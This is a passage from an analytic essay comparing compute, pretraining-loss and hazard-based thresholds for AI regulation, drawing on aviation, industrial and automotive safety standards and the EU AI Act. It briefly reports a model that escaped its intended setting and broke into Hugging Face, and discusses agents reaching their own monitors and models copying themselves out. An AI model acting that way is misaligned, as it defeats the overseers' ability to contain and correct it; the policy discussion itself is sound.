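OpenAI's models illustrate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company's pretraining results barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose release disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3,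 so it still matters.

The most direct evidence against a high threshold came from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If the 2023 order had still been in force, its general reporting rule would have missed these models.

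Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. This qualifies the claim that compute is easy to verify. A cloud provider with access to the records may be able to check it, but outsiders have had to guess.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can spend enormous amounts of compute on experiments and then use what it learned to train an efficient model. A developer's total computing power might therefore be more informative than the size of any single run. The 2023 order included a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters.

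### Pretraining loss as a replacement

If better methods can make up for compute, one response is to measure what pretraining achieves. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over a body of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale, and lower is better on both. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

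On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Under his proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

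Loss has an important advantage over a FLOP count because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

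The size of this acceleration is in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. He also reports that OpenAI describes the test data as limited. A safety rule that depended on these figures would need a larger test set.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

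| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

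The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are not comparable, because each company measured its models on its own code. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Kaplan also objects that companies can change the number by altering the training mix or the format of the test. Even honest companies may get figures that don't match. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per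 token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model would give Z zero probability, its loss would be infinite on any test containing a Z, and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

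The remaining drawback is that if a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think further training could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. A limit on loss would not prevent that, and those systems could then build stronger ones.

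Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support even a simple version of the proposal, if a reasonable third party enforces it. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit prevented them from using. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, but they think the time gained would probably be worthwhile either way.

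Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to in this exchange, since Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would have auditors inside the companies check the results. These measures would be much more informative than a FLOP count. But a regulator couldn't see a model's own results until the company had trained it, and early warning was the main reason to use compute.

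### The dispute over 10²⁵

A draft bill circulating in Congress in October 2026 would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attributed the bill to Anthropic and wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

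Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's call for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned that compliance costs would favour rich laboratories over small ones. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years, so on Sacks's figures the threshold matches the leading models of 2023.

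Kaplan's disclosure four days later gives defenders of the lower threshold a good answer. If most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss them, and so would one of 10²⁷. A threshold meant to cover Anthropic's frontier models has to be below 10²⁶. A training run of 10²⁵ operations also produces a better model now than it did in 2023. If methods became, say, three times as efficient each year, after three years such a run would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations with the old methods.

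This answers the objection that 10²⁵ is far from the frontier, but not the worry about small developers. Heim and Koessler count cheaper chips as a reason to raise thresholds over time, because more companies will be able to afford a training run of that size, and better algorithms as a reason to lower them. Both trends are under way, so there is no neutral way to keep a threshold up to date. How much a low threshold hurts a startup depends mostly on what the law requires above it. Most startups could tolerate a notice and a few tests, but they might not be able to tolerate permanent outside evaluators. A law can also add a second condition, such as the number of users, which Heim and Koessler suggest, or revenue, which California's SB 53 uses for some of its duties.

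Forecasts support Sacks's prediction that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. In 2024, Hooker expected the EU's threshold to affect only a handful. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). If outside estimates of training compute are generally too high, as they were for Claude, the real numbers may be lower.

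Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, a more manageable number for a regulator. This resembles Hooker's moving threshold and would address much of Sacks's complaint. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else trains a bigger one, and if the largest run grew fourfold each year, the threshold would stop covering a record-size model after about 20 months. The threshold would also depend on the least efficient developer. If the largest run had used 10²⁷ operations, as Sacks's figure implies, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would again fall below it.

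## The case for hazard: engineering standards and product safety rules

People who would match safety effort to hazard argue that precautions should depend on the harm a system could do where it is used, regardless of how sophisticated or valuable it is. People are harmed by what a system does in a particular place, and compute, loss and capability scores leave most of that out because they describe only the model. A few hundred lines of code that set the dose on a radiotherapy machine can kill a patient, while a far more capable model that only recommends films can do little harm. Engineers have set precautions roughly according to hazard for decades in aircraft, factories and cars, so there is much more experience with this approach than with capability thresholds.

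### Safety outside the model

The best-known version of this argument for AI is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Its main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as ordinary emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

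They find the same problem elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns general laboratory work, so a model guaranteed not to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could help a disinformation campaign. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

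Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would still have testers attack models, but because they think any model can be misused, the purpose would be to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They would therefore measure capability too, and the results would guide email providers and other defenders as well as the model's developer.

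Despite the essay's broad title, its claim is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. A longer essay by the same two writers, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), develops the idea into a general strategy of resilience, in which society strengthens defences that work regardless of which models attackers have.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Model-level measures matter most when nobody knows how the model will be used, as is usual with general-purpose models. Downstream defences also vary in quality, with good filters for email but no equivalent for pathogens.

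AI agents weaken the argument from missing context. If someone asks an agent to research a victim, write the email and build the fake web page, the agent can see the whole plan unless the attacker divides the work among several sessions. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case, because there was no malicious user and the model got out of the setting OpenAI had put it in. If an agent is capable enough, its setting depends partly on its capability.

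Hazard estimates also go out of date. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly downloadable models added little risk beyond existing tools in automated detection of software flaws. Two years later, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for its hacking ability. Astra isn't openly downloadable, but nobody should rely on the 2024 estimate now.

### Aviation software: severity alone

Engineering standards use hazard to determine what work developers must do. DO-178C is the main guidance for software on commercial aircraft. Before developers apply it, a separate safety assessment determines how a software failure would affect the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which sets the number of objectives developers must meet.

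| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

One objective is that tests have run every statement in the program. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their level (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). A complex entertainment system might have no objectives to meet, while a small program that moves the control surfaces could have 71.

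The top three levels differ more than the totals suggest. According to Rapita Systems, a supplier to the industry, developers must satisfy 33 of the objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C "with independence", which means that someone other than the author checks the work.

The level depends only on severity, not on how likely the software is to fail. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) explains in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that software does not fail at random, unlike hardware, which wears out at measurable rates, and that DO-178C does not accept reliability figures for software. Without a valid probability, the most cautious assumption is that the failure will happen, which leaves severity as the only measure. Safety effort can therefore be scaled by hazard even when failure data are scarce, but this is more expensive because unlikely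 disasters get the same treatment as likely ones.

The approach has a good record. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper from soon after DO-178C appeared, reports that no fatal commercial accident had been attributed to a software error in about two decades under the previous edition. Holloway also identifies an assumption behind that record: correct software is safe only if engineers have already found the hazards and given the software the right requirements.

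In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. A hazard-based rule ties safety effort to an estimate of the hazard, and a manufacturer that makes its own estimate has an incentive to keep it low.

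### Factories and cars: adding likelihood

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, from crane load indicators to railway signals. It works with probabilities. Engineers decide how often they can tolerate an accident, estimate how often it would happen without protection, and divide:

required risk reduction = accident frequency without protection ÷ tolerable frequency

They then assign the reduction to a safety function, a specific protective action. The IEC (2022), the international body that publishes the standard, gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. There are four safety integrity levels. Level 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, so level 4 reduces it by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity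 levels*, a level 3 function has a probability of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 of failing each time it is needed, and a level 4 function is a tenth as likely to fail.

Suppose an unprotected vessel would burst and kill someone once in 10 years, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, which is level 3. If a blast wall would already prevent nine in ten of those deaths, the same valve on the same vessel has to provide only a factor of 500, which is level 2. The IEC stresses that the level is a property of the safety function, so a supplier can't make a plant safe just by selling it a highly rated part.

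ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars and rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

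The US road safety agency, NHTSA, applied this method to steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. In one scenario, the car swerves without warning at over 100 km/h on a country road and hits an oncoming vehicle. This scenario is rated level D because people could die (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time in such conditions (E4), and the driver can do almost nothing (C3).

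Now suppose a manufacturer puts the same steering unit into a vehicle so slow that a swerve would cause only light or moderate injuries. Severity falls to S1. If the other ratings stay the same, the level falls to B. The standard gives the levels in a table, but for ratings of 1 and above simple addition reproduces it:

| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | Quality management |

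The country road gives 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the slow vehicle gives 1 + 4 + 3 = 8. The unit's complexity, its price and the number of people who want one aren't part of the sum. The same unit can also have different levels for different hazards. For one system, NHTSA rated loss of steering control at D, misleading feedback through the steering wheel at B and extra drag from the rear wheels at A.

Van Eikema Hommes objects that the two extra ratings, exposure and controllability, can exempt a deadly hazard from special safety work. The example is a car leaving a motorway on a tight curve with adaptive cruise control on. Its radar may stop detecting the vehicle ahead, and the car may hit it. Severity is S3, but leaving a motorway rates only E2 for exposure, and the standard's examples suggest a controllability of C1 or lower. The total is at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so this scenario requires no special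 safety work. The final rating could be higher, since ISO 26262 uses the worst situation for each hazard. But Van Eikema Hommes doubts there is evidence for such an optimistic view of drivers. Analysts without data often rely on expert judgment, and people are bad at estimating the chances of rare events.

Some in the car industry reply that ignoring likelihood would be expensive. Others think that the extra cost would be small when spread over a large production run, or that designing safety in from the start may add no cost. The disagreement matters for AI, where data are scarcer than for cars.

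### Laboratories and consumer products

Laboratory biosafety levels are also based on hazard. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4, where staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets, is for agents such as the Ebola virus. The level depends on the procedure as well as the pathogen, because growing a virus produces much more of it than a swab contains. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance accepted level 2 for routine diagnostic tests but called for level 3 when laboratories grew the virus. The level didn't depend on the value of the research, so a team close to a vaccine needed the same containment as a team repeating an old experiment.

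Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, but tied them mainly to a model's abilities, which are more like the pathogen than the procedure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, allows companies to sell only safe consumer products. A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers. A kitchen knife has to be sharp, so its sharpness doesn't make it unsafe.

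The definition covers free products as well as paid ones. The regulation sets a minimum standard, so a product does not count as dangerous merely because a safer one is feasible or already on sale.

The talking toy bear would get much closer attention under these rules than under a company's capability thresholds. Toys have their own EU safety law, and the general regulation covers risks that more specific laws leave out. An assessment must consider vulnerable users such as children, how a product's appearance affects the way people use it, its protection against malicious outsiders where that affects safety, and any "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The manufacturer must analyse the risks before the bear goes on sale, however capable or outdated its model is. A toy bear doesn't need to discuss where a child might find matches, so that risk is hard to defend as compatible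 with the product's use.

These methods are good for deciding which of two hazards deserves more work, but someone still has to judge how much risk people should bear. ISO 26262, for example, defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" and, as Van Eikema Hommes notes, does not define that phrase further.

The regulation also does little about the research agent, because it covers only items that consumers are meant or likely to use, and only when a company supplies them. An agent that works only inside the company that made it is outside the rules, even if it holds many passwords. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) complains that many proposals for regulating advanced AI fail to face "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". A rule that begins at the point of sale has this weakness, because a dangerous model can do harm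 while its developer is still testing it. Scaling by hazard doesn't require such a rule, though, since biosafety levels apply inside the laboratory, before there is any product.

### What carries over to AI

These standards assume that engineers can list what a system does. For steer-by-wire, NHTSA identified 24 functions and asked how each could go wrong, such as by doing nothing, doing too much or acting in the wrong direction. It found 138 possible malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to at least one of six hazards. The analysts then rated the hazards across 14 driving situations.

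A hospital could do something similar for its triage tool. The tool might rank a patient too low or too high, leave someone out, or respond too late, and doctors know roughly the consequences of each error. Nobody could write the equivalent list for the general-purpose model the tool is built on, because that model's functions include whatever its users think of asking for.

The standards also rely on people being able to recognise a failure. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. A model that writes a persuasive email for a fraudster is working as designed, so this definition would exclude the harm. Van Eikema Hommes makes a related criticism about cars, where two systems can each work correctly but together cause a crash.

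Failure is harder still to recognise without a full specification. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to a bad specification and only 15% to design and implementation. Developers don't specify a language model's answer to every prompt, so testers often have nothing exact to check an answer against. Some familiar tests are also less informative. Running every statement in an ordinary program exercises most of its logic, but a single prompt can run almost all of a language model's code, because the same arithmetic handles every word. The tester then learns very little about how the model will handle the next prompt. Holloway found that the aviation standard barely explains how each objective contributes to safety, which makes it hard to know which objectives would still be worth meeting for a language model.

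Work on applying these standards to AI has gone furthest where the AI's task is narrow. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, a newer standard for AI in road vehicles, to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO 26262 still governs the complete system and its conventional parts. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) addresses a harder task, perception in self-driving cars, which can require level D. It proposes a separate monitor for the AI component to serve as the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires.

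Work on general-purpose models is at an earlier stage. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) offers a framework for assessing the risks of large language models, and *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) deals with agents. Both cite IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and their titles limit the setting to systems engineering and critical systems, respectively. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites the same standards in discussing safety benchmarks, which usually score a model without reference to where it will be used.

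The separate monitor is probably the most useful idea to borrow. If a language model sets the pressure in a chemical plant, engineers can fit a simple valve that opens at 2.6 bar whatever the model does, and put most of their effort into proving that the valve is reliable, rather than the model. They still need a rough estimate of how often the model will order a dangerous pressure. If it does so once a year instead of once in ten years, the valve must be ten times as reliable, which is one integrity level higher.

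This works only while the safeguard is independent of the thing it guards against. A language model's output can't stop a spring-loaded valve from opening, but the research agent's passwords might give it access to the computers that run its monitors. Engineers would have to remove that access before they could give the monitors much credit for reducing risk.

A US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, takes another approach that would suit agents. It assesses software by combining severity with the degree of control the software has, including its autonomy and authority to issue commands. This needs no failure data, and it would rank the research agent above a tool that only advises. But Van Eikema Hommes warns against giving too much credit for human involvement. Aviation crews have lost track of what a partly automated system was doing, so software that shares control with people can be as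 risky as software that acts alone. Nurses who have learned to trust the triage ranking may likewise miss its mistakes.

If a regulator instead borrowed the aviation rule and rated a general-purpose model on severity alone, the rating would end up close to a capability threshold, because without a fixed setting, the worst harm the model could do would depend mostly on its capabilities. A hazard rating differs from a capability rating only once someone has settled how people will use the model and what it can access. The toy maker and the hospital can settle that for their own products. The company that trained the model can do so for its research agent, but not for customers it doesn't know.

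## How the EU AI Act combines hazard and capability

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for AI systems with a settled use and another for general-purpose AI models, which customers can put to almost any use. Both can apply to a product such as the talking bear. The bear is an AI system, and the duties attached to it depend on what it is for. The developer of the general-purpose model inside it has duties that depend mainly on how capable the model is.

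### Four tiers of use

Lawmakers sorted AI systems into tiers, with stricter rules for the uses they considered more dangerous:

- Some practices are illegal. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are legal if the companies behind them meet a long list of requirements.
- Systems that talk to people or generate realistic content carry transparency duties. Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, for example.
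- Everything else, such as a spam filter, is in the minimal tier, where the Act adds almost nothing.

A system can be in two tiers at once, since a high-risk chatbot still has to make clear that it is a chatbot.

The tiers depend mostly on use, but capability and safeguards matter to the newest bans. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It bans systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material, or if its design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. Two image generators with identical abilities can therefore be treated differently.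 This is a test of residual risk, and the Omnibus's preamble leaves companies free to develop the underlying ability.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act gives two routes into the high-risk tier. One route covers AI that is a safety component of a product already regulated by EU law, such as a toy, lift or medical device, or that is itself such a product. Product law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that the aim is to cover AI that affects safety without burdening low-risk products that contain AI.

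The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, performance or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that decides when the doors may close still counts, but software that picks the music does not. A program that saves energy by adjusting the lift's speed might count, depending on what happens when it fails, which is the same analysis that car and aircraft engineers already do.

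The other route is a list, Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area the list names particular uses. A system on the list can still escape the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

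- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions and does not replace human judgment without proper review;
- it only prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Software that files job applications by department could qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants could not. This is partly because the exemption excludes all systems that profile people, that is, automatically evaluate personal characteristics such as health or performance at work.

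Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities on request. They have the same incentive to underrate the hazard that Boeing had when it rated its own flight software. The Commission tries to limit this problem in its draft guidelines. According to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier with disclaimers or a narrow description of the product. The law firm Freshfields reports that a provider can't avoid it by splitting a high-risk system into several cooperating agents either, except for parts that are truly separable and do only procedural or preparatory work.

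Once a system is in the tier, its provider must run a risk management process, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also meet appropriate standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, have the system assessed before sale, and report serious incidents afterwards. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act uses hazard to decide which systems need the most work, but whether that work is finished depends on residual risk. The provider must judge the residual risk from each hazard acceptable, and the Act gives no figure for what is acceptable.

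### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed both dates because national authorities and technical standards weren't ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the standards as a major obstacle.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
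|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency | In force since 2 August 2026; generators already on sale then had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial |
| General-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
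| High-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The capability rules already apply to the largest developers, but the main hazard rules have not yet taken effect. Even when they do, a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date for its category will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical ones for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

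The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028.

### Models with high-impact capabilities

For models, the Act starts with capability. *Recital 111*, part of its preamble, states that systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm across the EU, "result from particularly high capabilities". *Article 51* therefore classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Omnibus did not change this threshold.

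The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve. The 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so the presumption will fit the definition less well as more ordinary models cross it. To deal with this, the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lets a developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

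The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The annex that guides these decisions, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of end users. These criteria measure exposure, so the capability half of the Act also depends partly on exposure. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) studied the reach criterion for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

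Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties take up only a few lines of the Act. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns them into a procedure:

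1. The company writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and explains which risks it will accept.
2. For each model it identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
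4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards, or restrict, postpone or withdraw the model.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

The Code's approach resembles the companies' own frameworks, but companies that sign it no longer choose all the dangers they assess. Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to assess the risk of cyberattacks even though its own policy has no threshold for them. The Code also requires companies to judge the residual risk and to analyse a model's tendencies, tools and users as well as its abilities.

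Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and several other developers signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Providers can rely on an approved code to show that they comply with the Act, but the Omnibus's preamble describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. In particular, following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

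### The three deployments under the Act

Suppose the company that trained the model behind the bear, the triage tool and the research agent used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. Its duties as a model provider are the same for all three. The duties attached to the systems differ:

| Deployment | Tier | Duties that come with the use |
|---|---|---|
| Toy chatbot | Transparency, and possibly high-risk | Make clear that it is a machine; mark its generated speech; the high-risk duties from August 2028 if they apply |
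| Triage tool | High-risk | The full list from December 2027, plus oversight by the hospital |
| Research agent | Probably minimal | Almost none |

The triage tool is the easiest to classify, because Annex III names systems for triaging emergency patients. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because the tool's ranking influences nurses' decisions and evaluating people's health from their records looks like profiling. The tool is probably also a medical device, which would put it on the product route as well. Under the Omnibus, a system on both routes follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, but the two routes have different starting dates, so a cautious supplier would aim to comply by the earlier one.

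The bear is harder to classify. Its AI might count as a safety component if bad advice to a child is a failure that endangers health, or the maker might have to treat the AI as the toy itself. Either way, the AI would be high-risk only if toy law also required an outside assessment. Toy law generally lets manufacturers check their own toys where official standards cover the hazards, but an outside assessment becomes much more likely if no standard covers what a toy tells a child. Whether or not the bear is high-risk, the Act already prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort behaviour in seriously harmful ways, so a bear that coaxed children into dangerous stunts could be illegal.

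The research agent is probably the most hazardous of the three, but software research is not on the Annex III list, and the agent isn't part of a regulated product. The Act also excludes some research and development from its scope. Any protection comes from the rules for models. The Code requires its signatories to consider loss of control and to guard against a model copying itself out of the company. These duties clearly apply here because the company also sells the model. The Act is less clear about unreleased models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its preamble suggests that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the rules, but the binding text refers to placing models on the market.

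If the hospital turns a general-purpose chatbot into a triage system, the hospital becomes the provider and must meet all the obligations for high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that did so anyway would have the same obligations but less help in meeting them.

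When a company modifies someone else's model, the model duties usually stay with the original provider. As a rough guide, the Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the toy maker would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP on retraining, which it would not do just to give a bear a friendlier voice.

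### Ebers's objections

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ebers (2024) agrees with the Act's stated principle that higher risk should bring stricter rules, but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. Ebers discloses that CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the paper.

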